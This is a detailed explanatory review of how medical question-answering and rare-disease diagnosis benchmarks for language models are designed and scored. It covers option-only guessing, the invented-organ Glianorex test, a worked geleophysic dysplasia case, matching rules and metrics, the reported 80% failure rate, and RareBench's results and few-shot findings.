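A fair test of whether models notice a missing answer has to include questions whose correct answer is still there. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) deleted the correct answers to 40% of the questions in a reading test. With "none of these" listed as an option, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly answered 10% of the questions with no correct answer and wrongly declined to answer 18% of the others. It did much worse on medical questions with images, where the prompt allowed "none" as a reply but did not list it as an option. The model chose an answer for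 54% of the questions with no correct answer, and nine smaller models did so for 96% to 100%.

### Answering without the question

Cocchieri and colleagues also repeated the FreeMedQA experiment of hiding the question and showing only the options. They tried it on their three most reliable models, and the results were well above the 25% expected from chance:

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU, medical subjects |
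|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 44.1% | 41.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.8% | 39.0% | 52.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.0% | 36.6% | 48.4% |

The paper reports that some models exceed 50% with the question hidden, but this is true only on the MMLU subjects. The highest score was GPT-5-mini's 61.1% on clinical knowledge. The prompt told the models that they had trained on the test and should recall the answer from memory, which may have made them try harder than a neutral prompt would.

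GPT-5-mini's reasoning on one question shows how this can work without memory of the question. The options were a foot brace, two operations on the foot, and reassurance. The model inferred that the patient was a baby with an inward-turning foot. Because the flexible form of this condition usually corrects itself, it chose reassurance, which was correct. On another question, it guessed the wrong topic but still picked the correct option.

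The guessing formula can allow for such clues if GPT-5-mini's 44.1% replaces the 25% for blind guessing. The model's score of 94.4% on the standard MedQA questions would then imply that it knew 90.0% of the answers instead of 92.5%. It scored 90.1% on the open version. Clues in the options could therefore account for its whole drop in ReMedQA, if they help as much on the questions it doesn't know as on the rest.

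### An organ that does not exist

Hiding the question can't fully show whether a model is using clues or memory, because the model may have seen the real exam. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, avoided this problem by inventing an organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it. They produced 488 questions in all and also translated them into French. No model could have studied the subject before, and the models being tested were given the questions without the textbooks.

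The models averaged 63.8% on questions about a fictional organ, above the usual MedQA pass mark of 60%. Two physicians who tried 100 of the questions scored 27% each, about what guessing would give.

In a further test, DeepSeek-V3 scored 46.5% when given only the answer options and 70.1% when also given the question. Its written reasoning included exam tricks, such as preferring a very specific option when the others were generic. It also applied what it knew about real autoimmune diseases to the invented one, a reasonable way to guess that sometimes worked.

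The 63.8% probably overstates how well such tricks would work on a real exam, because language models wrote both the correct and the wrong options, and other models may be good at telling them apart. But even a model that could correctly guess 64% of the answers it didn't know would still need to know 86% of the answers to score 95% on MedQA. Test-taking skill can nevertheless hide how much a model doesn't know, since the remaining 14% is nearly three times the 5% that the score suggests.

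### What multiple choice is still good for

Even several critics of multiple choice defend it on practical grounds. Grading is easy and exact, whereas open answers need a judge whose grades someone must check. Lasik and colleagues recruited six medical experts to check their judge and collected about 1,200 annotations, but agreement between the judge and the experts was only moderate to good (kappa 0.649). Cocchieri and colleagues call multiple choice a practical screening tool that is necessary but not sufficient. *From Small to Large* recommends keeping the existing benchmarks but holding them to a higher standard.

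Multiple-choice tests also rank models fairly well when the models differ a lot in ability. In ReMedQA, the five large models finish in the same order in the standard and open versions. Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between the two versions, calculated from the table above, is 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. Mistakes in the answer keys don't seem to change the ranking much. When *From Small to Large* removed 125 questions whose keys Claude Opus 5.5 had judged wrong, outdated or ambiguous, its twelve models stayed in the same order.

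The format can also be made harder without new questions. Eltahir and colleagues pool the options of several questions into one list, and the model has to match each question to its answer. With five four-option questions there are 20 options, and the chance of guessing all five correctly is

15!/20! = 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 1 in 1.9 million,

against about 1 in 1,000 when each question keeps its own options. Grading stays exact. On the four main text benchmarks the rank correlation between ordinary and pooled scores was 0.87 to 0.97, but none of those four is a medical exam. On images and video it fell to between 0.65 and 0.82, and one model dropped from fourth place to last of nine. On the reading test, pooling cost the strongest model 3 points and the weakest 24, which is more evidence that ordinary multiple choice flatters weak models instead of underrating them.

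Multiple-choice scores are still useful for sorting strong models from weak ones. Changing the order or labels of the options doesn't undermine that use, and removing the options mostly doesn't either. The results on the Glianorex, an invented organ, weaken the case a little. Models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on the Glianorex questions, with MedQA scores accounting for about 60% of the variation, so a higher rank may partly reflect skill at exams. A score of 95% doesn't show that a model would diagnose 95% of patients correctly, or that it would notice when the right disease is missing from a list. Doctors' shortlists do sometimes omit the right disease, and the standard exam format never tests whether a model would notice.

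## One patient worked through: from findings to a score without a candidate list

When a model writes its own list of diseases instead of choosing a lettered answer, researchers have to turn the patient's record into a prompt, match the names in the reply to entries in a disease catalogue, and decide which entries count as correct. Their choices at each step can raise or lower the score. This section illustrates these effects with an invented patient, a six-year-old boy with geleophysic dysplasia 2.

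Geleophysic dysplasia is a rare inherited growth disorder. Children with it are short, with short hands and feet and full cheeks, and they can develop a narrowed windpipe and thickened heart valves. The disorder has three types, each with its own gene. Changes in *ADAMTSL2* cause type 1 and changes in *FBN1* cause type 2. These two types each account for about half of patients, and type 3 is very rare. A doctor can recognize the disorder from the physical findings and X-rays but needs a genetic test to determine the type.

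### The record

Two studies describe the procedure in enough detail to follow. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, tested seven language models on 5,213 patients. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, tested nine on a later, larger release of the same collection. Both used phenopackets, which curators prepare from published case reports. Each phenopacket is a standard machine-readable record of one patient's findings and confirmed diagnosis.

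The boy's findings are typical ones taken from OMIM's entry for his disease, *GELEOPHYSIC DYSPLASIA 2; GPHYSD2*, and from a real child whom Tao, Wei and colleagues describe in *Geleophysic dysplasia caused by a mutation in FBN1* (2021).

| Part of the record | Contents | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and age | Boy, aged 6; first signs in infancy | Yes |
| Observed findings | Short stature, small hands, full cheeks, long philtrum (the groove above the lip), thin upper lip, tracheal stenosis (a narrowed windpipe), mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), delayed bone age, epiphyseal dysplasia (abnormal ends of the bones) | Yes |
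| Excluded findings | Ectopia lentis (a displaced lens in the eye), enlarged liver and spleen, aortic dissection, intellectual disability | Yes |
| Genetic result | A disease-causing change in *FBN1* | No |
| Diagnosis | Geleophysic dysplasia 2, OMIM number 614185 | No |
| Source | Title and identifier of the case report | No |

A phenopacket distinguishes findings that a doctor ruled out from findings that nobody mentioned. Tao and colleagues do the same in a table of published *FBN1* patients, marking each finding as present, absent or not available. An absent finding can be a strong clue. Changes in *FBN1* can also cause Weill–Marchesani syndrome, which likewise makes children short with stubby fingers but typically displaces the lens too. The boy's lenses are in place, so that syndrome is less likely. In the collection that Jiang and colleagues used, the average patient has about nine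 observed findings and thirteen excluded ones.

A record's identifier or file path can reveal the diagnosis, so Jiang and colleagues let only a fixed set of fields through and ran a program that searched the prompts for disease identifiers, gene names and similar leaks. To test the program, they planted a diagnosis among a patient's findings, and the program caught it. They left in words that a finding and the diagnosis share, because these are part of the standard vocabulary. This overlap occurs in 34.7% of cases, as with *epiphyseal dysplasia* and geleophysic dysplasia. The shared word probably doesn't help much here, since many skeletal diseases have "dysplasia" in their names.

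The record can also be incomplete, because the doctors who wrote the case report may have left something out or the curator who chose the HPO terms may have missed something. If nobody recorded the boy's narrowed windpipe, the model would lack one of the better clues to his disease, and its score would be lower because of someone else's omission.

### The prompt

Reese and colleagues wrote a program, phenopacket2prompt, that fills in a fixed template with the patient's sex, the age at which the disease began and the age at the last examination, followed by the observed and excluded findings. If doctors examined the patient at several ages, each age gets its own list. The boy's prompt would give his age as six and the onset of his disease as infancy, then list short stature, small hands and the other observed findings, with a displaced lens among the excluded findings. The model then has to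 reply with a differential diagnosis as a list of disease names.

For four of the seven models, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Reese and colleagues also tried prompts in the style that earlier work had used for that model. Those prompts did better, so the reported scores for these four models come from them. The three OpenAI models were tested only with the template, and a tailored prompt might have raised their scores too.

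Jiang and colleagues used a stricter format. They asked for exactly ten diagnoses, most likely first, one per line, with standard disease names and no explanation. Their prompt ends with "List the 10 most likely rare genetic diagnoses, ranked." This reveals that the disease is rare and genetic, though it doesn't provide a candidate list. A doctor who sees a short child with noisy breathing doesn't know that and must also consider asthma, poor nutrition and hormone deficiencies.

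The ten-line format keeps replies short and easy for software to read. Jiang and colleagues capped them at 384 tokens and turned off extended reasoning where a model allowed it. The exam studies suggest that models can do worse when they reason less before answering, so these scores may understate the models' ability. By contrast, the prompt in *NEJM Reasoning Subset test*, a set of *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) cases on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tells the model to think step by step, give at least ten diagnoses and cover a wide range of possibilities. A model that follows these instructions is less likely to use three of its ten lines for the three types of geleophysic dysplasia.

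### From names to catalogue entries

Suppose that the model's reply for the boy begins like this:

1. Acromicric dysplasia
2. Geleophysic dysplasia 1
3. Geleophysic dysplasia

Acromicric dysplasia is another disorder that changes in *FBN1* cause, also with short stature and short hands. The other seven lines name unrelated diseases.

Software can't score these names until it has linked them to catalogue entries. Reese and colleagues first looked for an exact match among the names and synonyms in Mondo, the ontology that links disease catalogues. This step recognizes an older name such as "geleophysic dwarfism" as long as Mondo lists it as a synonym. For the remaining names, a second program picked the closest Mondo entry if the similarity was above a threshold the team had set by experiment. The program can match a made-up name to a real disease, perhaps even the right one, if the threshold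 is too low, and it rejects real diseases with slightly unusual names if the threshold is too high.

Together the two steps found an entry for about 95% of the names. At that rate, about 40% of ten-name lists would contain at least one unmapped name, if the failures are independent. An unmapped name can't score, even if it is a correct name that Mondo lacks. Software can either leave its line empty or remove the line, which moves every later answer up a rank.

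Jiang and colleagues examined the disease names that their mapper failed to match. The mapper used a fixed dictionary of names and synonyms and rejected any match that would change a subtype number, so "geleophysic dysplasia 1" could not be matched to type 2. Two clinical experts reviewed 400 failures from four models without knowing which model had produced each one. In a random sample of 190 unmatched names, they judged about half to be invalid or invented diseases. Between 22% and 23% were real names that the mapper should have matched. The rest included real diseases that are not in OMIM and names that were broader or narrower than any OMIM entry.

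When the team added the experts' corrections, five to nine patients got a different first answer, and none of the new answers was right. Jiang and colleagues conclude that mapping failures do not explain the models' low scores. This may well be correct, but the test is too small to establish it. The four models' first answers were right about one time in ten. At that rate, five to nine new first answers would all be wrong by chance 39% to 59% of the time.

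For at least one model, format failures lowered the score much more than missing synonyms did. OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model, produced no usable list for 955 of the 2,227 test patients (43%), and each of those patients counts as a miss. Its first answer was right for only 2% of patients, which reflects its trouble with the ten-line format as well as its medical knowledge.

Language models often write wrong identifiers, so asking them for OMIM numbers is unreliable. Some researchers have asked for the gene instead. Reese and colleagues criticize this because one gene can cause many diseases. In the boy's case, a model that wrongly diagnosed acromicric dysplasia would answer *FBN1* and get full credit.

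### Which entries count as correct

The confirmed diagnosis is geleophysic dysplasia 2, which the model didn't write. Whether its list is a success depends entirely on the matching rule:

| Rule | First line that counts | The boy's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Only the exact OMIM entry | None | Miss |
| Also a broader name that covers it | Geleophysic dysplasia | 3 |
| Also any other genetic type | Geleophysic dysplasia 1 | 2 |
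| Also a closely related disease | Acromicric dysplasia | 1 |

The exact-entry rule requires information that the prompt doesn't contain. Without a genetic test, even an excellent doctor could only guess between types 1 and 2, and would be right about half the time. A model can avoid guessing by listing both types, but that uses two of its ten lines.

For this reason, Reese and colleagues also accept a broader name, and they give geleophysic dysplasia as an example. If any broader name counted, "skeletal dysplasia" would be a correct answer for the boy and for patients with hundreds of other diseases, so they require the confirmed diagnosis to be a "close descendant" of the model's answer in Mondo.

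Their paper is less clear about how to score the second line of the boy's list, "geleophysic dysplasia 1". Under the scoring rule in its methods, this answer should be wrong, because type 1 is not a broader name for type 2. But Reese and colleagues also write that they treat all genetic forms of a disease as equivalent, which would make it right. The difference matters most for Exomiser, the non-LLM software they compared with the language models. Exomiser ranks catalogued diseases by how well they fit a patient's HPO terms, and its answers are typically numbered types.

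Jiang and colleagues score against OMIM entries, which is stricter, so the two teams' scores would probably differ even if they had tested the same model on the same patients.

### Human graders, LLM judges and ontology mapping

Reese and colleagues found 36 earlier studies of language models on differential diagnosis. In 34 of them, people, usually doctors, graded the model's answers by comparing them with the confirmed diagnosis. Results varied widely even among studies that used the same NEJM cases.

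Part of the reason is that doctors disagree about how to score an answer. Reese and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman in which two scorers agreed on only 66% of their scores for 80 NEJM cases. The scorers used a scale with several levels, so some disagreements were about how close an answer came, not whether it was right. In one case, a pregnant woman had a heart attack, probably from a tear in a coronary artery. GPT-4's list included peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle around childbirth. That diagnosis is wrong, but a generous grader might give it some credit because it is also a serious heart complication of pregnancy.

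Lenient scoring can raise a model's reported accuracy considerably. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested a version of OpenAI's o1 on 143 NEJM cases. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the model's list contained the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases. Counting near misses raises this to 97.9% and lowers the miss rate from about one in five to about one in fifty.

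Human graders also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer because they don't recognize the name. For example, a grader outside the specialty could easily not know that Riley–Day syndrome is the same disease as hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathy type III.

An LLM judge can recognise more synonyms than most doctors can, and it can grade thousands of replies. When LLM judges erred in the exam studies, they were usually too lenient, especially towards their own answers. In the boy's case, the grade would depend on whether "geleophysic dysplasia 1" counts as close enough to type 2. Unless the instructions cover subtypes, two LLM judges could grade it differently, and so could one judge before and after an update.

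Ontology mapping is the most consistent of the three methods because the same list always gets the same score, and anyone with the software can check it. If each of the seven models in Reese and colleagues' study wrote ten names per patient, there would be about 365,000 names to grade, and ontology mapping is the only practical way to grade that many without an LLM. It typically fails when the dictionary lacks a real disease name or when the closest match leads to the wrong entry.

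Reese and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that their method eliminates subjective choices. They still had to choose the similarity threshold and decide how close a "close descendant" must be. The advantage is that they made these choices once, applied them to every model, and published them.

The method also works better for genetic diseases than for general medicine. In one NEJM case, the final diagnosis was "*Staphylococcus aureus* bacteremia and infection of a vascular graft". GPT-4 suggested an infected heart valve and did not name the bacterium. No single catalogue entry covers the final diagnosis, so a program can't easily mark GPT-4's answer, though a doctor can explain which part is wrong.

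### From ranks to a score

After matching, each patient has a rank or a miss. Suppose there are five patients, with the boy second, and that a broader name counts. The ranks are 1, 3, miss, 7 and miss. With *N* patients, the two main formulas are

hit@*k* = (1/*N*) Σ 1[ rankᵢ ≤ *k* ]

MRR = (1/*N*) Σ 1/rankᵢ

with 1[…] defined as in the ReMedQA formulas. MRR is the mean reciprocal rank, and a miss adds zero to it. The median rank is the middle position when the patients are sorted from best to worst, with misses at the end.

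| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| hit@1 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| hit@3 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| hit@10 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Median rank | 1, 3, **7**, miss, miss | 7 |
| MRR | (1 + 1/3 + 0 + 1/7 + 0) / 5 | 0.30 |

The boy, whose disease came third, gets the same Hit@1 score as a patient whose disease never appeared. That is too harsh if a doctor will read the whole list. Hit@10 is too lenient, because a diagnosis in tenth place counts as much as one in first, although a doctor might run several tests before getting to it.

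The choice between hit@1 and hit@10 can change which model scores higher. In Jiang and colleagues' test, MedGemma-27B included the right disease in its list of ten for 33.4% of patients, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 30.0%. But Qwen ranked the right disease first for 13.9% of patients, compared with 10.6% for MedGemma. MedGemma would be the better choice for suggesting diseases to a doctor who checks all ten, and Qwen for a program that shows only one.

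The median rank depends only on the middle patient, so it would still be 7 if the first patient's diagnosis dropped from first place to sixth. It has no numeric value when more than half the patients are misses, which is common in these tests. In Reese and colleagues' study, the best language model had the right diagnosis in its first ten for 36.8% of patients. Leaving out the misses would give a median of 3 for the five patients and make the model look much better than it is.

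MRR uses every rank but depends mostly on first places. Moving the fourth patient's diagnosis from seventh to third would add 0.04, while moving the boy's from third to first would add 0.13. Very different results can also have similar MRRs. A model that ranked the right disease third for all five patients would have an MRR of 0.33, barely above the 0.30 of the model here, which missed two of the five diagnoses.

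The matching rule affects all of these measures, even though the model's reply stays the same. If only the exact OMIM entry counts, the boy becomes a miss, hit@10 drops from 60% to 40%, MRR drops to 0.23, and the median patient is also a miss. If closely related diseases count, his rank rises to first, hit@1 doubles to 40%, and MRR rises to 0.43.

None of the measures depends on which other diseases are listed, so a list of ten that includes the right disease scores the same whether the other nine are sensible or absurd.

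### How strict scoring produced an 80% failure rate

In April 2026, news outlets reported that AI models fail at differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The figure comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a *JAMA Network Open* study that tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 interactive teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

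The models almost certainly chose from printed options. Rao and colleagues describe the questions as select-all-that-apply and write that they presented them "exactly as presented in the MSD Manual". In the MSD Manuals case *74 YO Woman with an episode of confusion*, the reader chooses "which of the following" common or dangerous diagnoses the doctor can't yet exclude, and may choose more than one. That question makes no sense without its options, and the wording is nearly the same in *Dyspnea and Back Pain in a 24-yr-old Man*, from the manual's North American edition, Merck Manuals.

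The paper's main text doesn't include a prompt, so this is an inference, but an earlier study from the same group supports it. In *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023) copied the manual's cases directly into ChatGPT. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can name a disease without help. In the hospital's press release, the lead author nevertheless says that models struggle at the "open-ended start of a case".

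The figure is so high largely because of the scoring. A medical student matched each reply to the manual's options, and the reply failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question has *m* options and a model judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it passes with probability *q*ᵐ. An analysis on the website Peter Attia MD puts the models' accuracy on these questions at around 75% with partial credit. If a question had six options, the pass rate would be

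0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18,

which is a failure rate of 82%. Even a model that judged 90% of options correctly would fail 47% of the questions. The calculation is rough, because errors cluster on hard questions and the number of options varies, but it shows that 75% accuracy and 80% failure can describe the same replies.

An accuracy of 75% is not impressive either, because if each option is a yes-or-no decision, tossing a coin would score 50% on average. The 75% is still higher than the 60.3% that ChatGPT scored in the 2023 study, which gave a point for each correct decision, but the two studies used somewhat different sets of cases.

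Differential diagnosis was the models' weakest area. After adjusting for other factors, Rao and colleagues found that accuracy on these questions was about 21 points lower than on questions about the final diagnosis. Public accounts made the contrast look larger. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but "failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis" more than 80% of the time. Only the first figure seems to allow partial credit. Without it, the failure rate for final diagnoses reached nearly 40%, according to the analysis on Attia's website. Iraola Iribarren (2026) then wrote for Euronews that models fail to produce "an appropriate early diagnosis" more than 80% of the time, which sounds as if they had missed the patient's disease.

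Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, so the scores are a baseline and not the best these models can do. They did not design the study to compare models with doctors, and it has no figure for how often a doctor would select exactly the right options.

The two kinds of scoring can treat the same answer to the boy's case differently. Suppose a select-all question listed six diseases, and the answer key contained geleophysic dysplasia and acromicric dysplasia. A model that selected both, but also Weill–Marchesani syndrome, would fail the question. If it listed the same three diseases in a phenotype-only test, it would score a hit at 3, regardless of where geleophysic dysplasia appeared among them.

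## RareBench: a list of 77 diseases in one task and no list in another

Chen and colleagues presented RareBench in August 2024 at KDD, a conference on data mining. It tests the same models with a candidate list and without one, which few benchmarks do. Later studies have often reused its patient cases, so their results give a rough record of progress since GPT-4.

The benchmark has four tasks. In Task 1, a model reads 87 hospital records and writes each patient's findings as HPO terms. GPT-4 did this poorly, with an F1 score of 24.5%. F1 combines the share of the model's terms that were correct with the share of the correct terms that it found. GPT-4 scored 64.9% at picking out the relevant words but only 38.7% at translating them into HPO terms.

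In Task 2, the model must judge whether a patient may have one named disease: amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a blood disorder called paroxysmal nocturnal hemoglobinuria, or a brain disorder called multiple system atrophy. GPT-4's scores correspond to 20 correct answers for 33 patients. The task only measures the share of true cases a model identifies, so a model that always answered yes would score 100%.

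Tasks 3 and 4 both ask for a differential diagnosis of ten diseases, but only Task 3 provides a candidate list.

### Task 3: ten picks from 77 diseases

Task 3 uses 527 admission records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. Sixty of the patients have one of 13 rare diseases, and the other 467 have one of 64 common diseases with similar findings. The model reads a patient's record, with the main complaint and medical history, and a list of all 77 diseases, then ranks the ten most likely.

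Chen and colleagues designed the task to test whether a model can tell rare diseases from common ones that resemble them. The overall score is a poor measure of that, because only 11% of the patients have a rare disease. GPT-4 included the correct disease among its ten diagnoses for 380 patients (72.1%). It could have reached that total while missing the diagnosis for all 60 patients with a rare disease, and the published results don't separate the two groups. The prompt's instruction to answer as a rare disease specialist may also have biased models toward rare diseases, even though nearly nine in ten patients have a common one.

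### Task 4: ten diseases without a list

Task 4 has 2,185 patients with 421 rare diseases. The prompt starts with "This rare disease patient suffers from symptoms", followed by the patient's findings. It then tells the model to "Enumerate the top 10 most likely diagnoses", one per line, and to "try to cover many unique possibilities". A separate instruction tells the model that it is a specialist in rare diseases.

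The model therefore has to come up with the names itself, but the first three words of the prompt indicate that the disease is rare. As with the prompt Jiang and colleagues used, the model can ignore the common diseases that a doctor would have to consider. The request for unique possibilities probably helps too, because it discourages lists full of subtypes.

The patients come from five sources:

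| Source | Patients | Diseases | Median findings per patient | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 74 | 9 | European database of rare metabolic diseases |
| LIRICAL | 370 | 252 | 11 | Published case reports |
| HMS | 88 | 39 | 17.5 | Outpatient clinic at Hannover Medical School, Germany |
| MME | 40 | 17 | 10.5 | Matchmaker Exchange, a network for finding disease genes |
| Peking Union | 1,063 | 16 in the public part | 16 in the public part | Hospital records |

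The disease counts come from the dataset's public page, where Chen and colleagues list 74 diseases for RAMEDIS; their paper gives 63. They have released only 75 of the 1,063 Peking Union patients, so nobody outside the team can repeat the full test. Later studies mostly use the 1,122 patients from the other four sources, or 1,197 if they include the 75 from Peking Union.

More than half of those 1,122 patients come from RAMEDIS, and 82 of them have the same disease. A model that always recognized that disease would gain about seven percentage points on the public set. LIRICAL is much more varied, with 370 patients and 252 diseases, most of which appear only once.

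Some of the findings listed for patients are also doubtful. Xueer Chen (2026) noticed in *CausalOdyssey* that some lists include terms such as "death in infancy", which came from general descriptions of the disease rather than from the patient, so a doctor making the diagnosis would not have them.

### The 2024 results

The models are now old, and the scores are mainly of historical interest. All are percentages of patients.

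| Model | Task 3, hit@1 | Task 3, hit@10 | Task 4, hit@1 | Task 4, hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.1% | 72.1% | 32.3% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 47.4% | 75.0% | 33.2% | 59.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.2% | 58.1% | 21.1% | 48.2% |
| GLM4 | 31.3% | 57.1% | 19.1% | 45.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 24.3% | 44.8% | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| HuatuoGPT2-7B | 18.6% | 40.8% | 11.4% | 28.1% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 9.7% | 22.8% | 5.0% | 10.7% |

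GPT-4's median rank was 3 with the list and 5 without it. No other model in the table had a median rank in the top ten on Task 4.

Every model in the table did better with the list, by 10 to 16 points at hit@10. Some of this gain comes from guessing, because ten random picks from 77 diseases include the right one 13.0% of the time. The guessing formula therefore becomes *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 10/77. For ChatGLM3-6B, a score of 22.8% implies that it got about 11.3% of cases right without guessing, almost the same as its 10.7% without a list. For GPT-4, the formula gives 67.9%, still nine points above its Task 4 score.

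Those nine points can't be attributed to the list, because the two tasks differ in several other ways. Most Task 3 patients have common diseases, which appear far more often in models' training data, while every Task 4 patient has a rare one. Task 3 gives the full hospital record, while most Task 4 cases give a list of findings. More than half of the Task 4 patients come from outside Peking Union. Some differences make Task 3 harder. For example, its common diseases were included because they resemble the rare ones.

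The 60 rare-disease patients in Task 3 are also in Task 4, so RareBench could have compared the same patients' scores with and without the list, which would have been fairer. With only 60 patients, this would give a rough estimate of the list's effect.

### Fifty physicians and 75 patients

Chen and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with doctors on 75 Peking Union patients and concluded that GPT-4 was on a par with experienced specialists. The patients had 16 diseases from five departments: cardiology, hematology, nephrology, neurology and pediatrics. Fifty physicians from 23 leading Chinese hospitals took part, ten for each department. Four physicians diagnosed each patient, so each physician saw six patients on average. They worked from the hospital record, after the researchers had deleted anything that might reveal the disease. If still unsure, they could consult books and the web.

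| | hit@1 | hit@3 | hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given a list of findings | 52.0% | 74.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4, given the record | 45.3% | 69.3% | 80.0% |
| Physicians, unaided | 40.7% | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| Physicians, with books and the web | 44.7% | 51.1% | 52.4% |

The widest gap at hit@1, 52.0% for GPT-4 against 40.7% for unaided physicians, compares different inputs. GPT-4 received findings already extracted from the record, while the physicians had to find them in the text. When GPT-4 read the same records, it scored 45.3% (34 of 75 patients), less than five points above the unaided physicians and less than one point above the physicians who could look things up. With 75 patients, the margin of error on GPT-4's score is about 11 points either way, so these differences are too small to separate GPT-4 from either group.

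Hit@10 is hardly fair to the physicians, though GPT-4 appears to be far ahead on it. GPT-4 had to name ten diseases, while the paper doesn't report how many the physicians named. They probably named very few, because their score rose by only 1.3 points between hit@3 and hit@10, about four of their 300 answers. A physician who names one or two diseases can't score a hit in fourth place or lower. The physicians' hit@10 would almost certainly have been higher if the team had asked them for ten diseases each, though nobody knows by how much.

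GPT-4's list of ten suggestions can still help a doctor. It includes the right disease for four patients in five, and some of those will be diseases the doctor had not thought of, though the doctor will also read at least nine wrong suggestions each time. The list's usefulness is a reason to use the model as an aid, but it doesn't show that the model diagnoses better than a specialist. Hit@1 is a better measure for that comparison because the model and the specialist each get one guess.

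The 75 patients also cover a narrow range of diseases, with three to eight patients per disease, and a model that knows a disease well will tend to diagnose most of those patients correctly. GPT-4 scored 52.0% on this set but 32.3% on all 2,185 patients, so these patients were easier than average, at least for GPT-4. Everyone did well in pediatrics and badly in cardiology, where symptoms overlap heavily.

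### Showing the model similar patients

The largest gains in RareBench came from dynamic few-shot prompting. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question. These examples are ordinarily random, but in the dynamic version a program finds the patients most similar to the one in question and shows the model their findings and confirmed diagnoses.

To find similar patients, the program has to give some findings more weight than others. Two patients who both have a displaced lens may well have the same disease, which is much less likely if all they share is a fever. Information content, IC(*t*) = −log( *n*(*t*) / *N* ), gives a finding a higher score the fewer diseases it occurs in.

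The program builds a network in which diseases connect to their findings, and findings connect to broader and narrower ones. It takes 40 random walks from each starting point, about a million in total, and at each step is more likely to move to findings with high information content. Findings and diseases that often appear close together on these walks get similar vectors of 256 numbers.

A patient's vector is the average of the vectors of his or her findings, weighted by information content. If *f*(*t*) is the vector for finding *t*, then for a patient with findings *t*₁ to *t*ₙ

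*v* = Σ IC(*t*ᵢ) *f*(*t*ᵢ) / Σ IC(*t*ᵢ)

If a patient has one finding that occurs in 926 diseases and another that occurs in nine, the findings score 2.3 and 6.9, so the rarer one supplies three quarters of the patient's vector. The program compares this vector with those of the other patients and puts the three closest patients in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues tried this with six models, not including GPT-4. On all 2,185 patients, three similar examples raised hit@1 by 108% on average, compared with 23% for three random ones. On the 75 patients from the physician study, the effect was dramatic:

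| Model | hit@1, no examples | hit@1, random examples | hit@1, similar examples | hit@10, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM3-Turbo | 21.3% | 25.3% | 72.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.3% | 16.0% | 66.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 36.0% | 37.3% | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| GLM4 | 37.3% | 40.0% | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.0% | 9.3% | 38.7% | 36.0% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 9.3% | 9.3% | 34.7% | 22.7% |

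With the examples, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, ranked the right disease first more often than GPT-4 did without them.

### Do the examples amount to a candidate list?

Three similar patients come with up to three diagnoses, and if one of these is correct, the model is close to answering a multiple-choice question. This could happen often on the 75 patients, because each shares a disease with at least two others in the set and the program is designed to find such matches.

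The scores fit this explanation. Random examples helped little, so the models weren't simply learning the answer format. Four of the six models had a higher hit@1 with similar examples than hit@10 without them. GLM3-Turbo, for example, listed the right disease among its ten answers for 60.0% of patients without similar examples, and put it first for 72.0% with them. For at least 12% of patients, then, it gave a correct name that was missing from its original ten. It most likely found that name in the examples.

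The gains were also smaller where diseases repeat less. The six models' average hit@1 rose by about 33 points on the 75 patients and about 12 points on all 2,185 (a 108% increase from 11%). The 2,185 patients have 421 diseases, many of which occur once or twice, so the program would often have had no patient with the same disease to show.

Copying diagnoses from the example patients doesn't fully explain the scores. The program chooses the three examples without regard to the model, so all six models could receive the same ones, yet their scores ranged from 34.7% to 72.0%. Some models were clearly better at judging which example fit. The study lacks a simple baseline that skips the language model and gives each patient the diagnosis of the most similar other patient. If that baseline scored 65%, the models would have contributed very little.

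Including similar past patients in the prompt is legitimate, since a hospital that has treated three patients with a disease should compare a fourth with them. But this works only when the disease is already in the records, and the resulting score is weak evidence of whether a model can think of a disease unprompted. Such scores belong with the results for candidate lists, even when the prompt contains no list.

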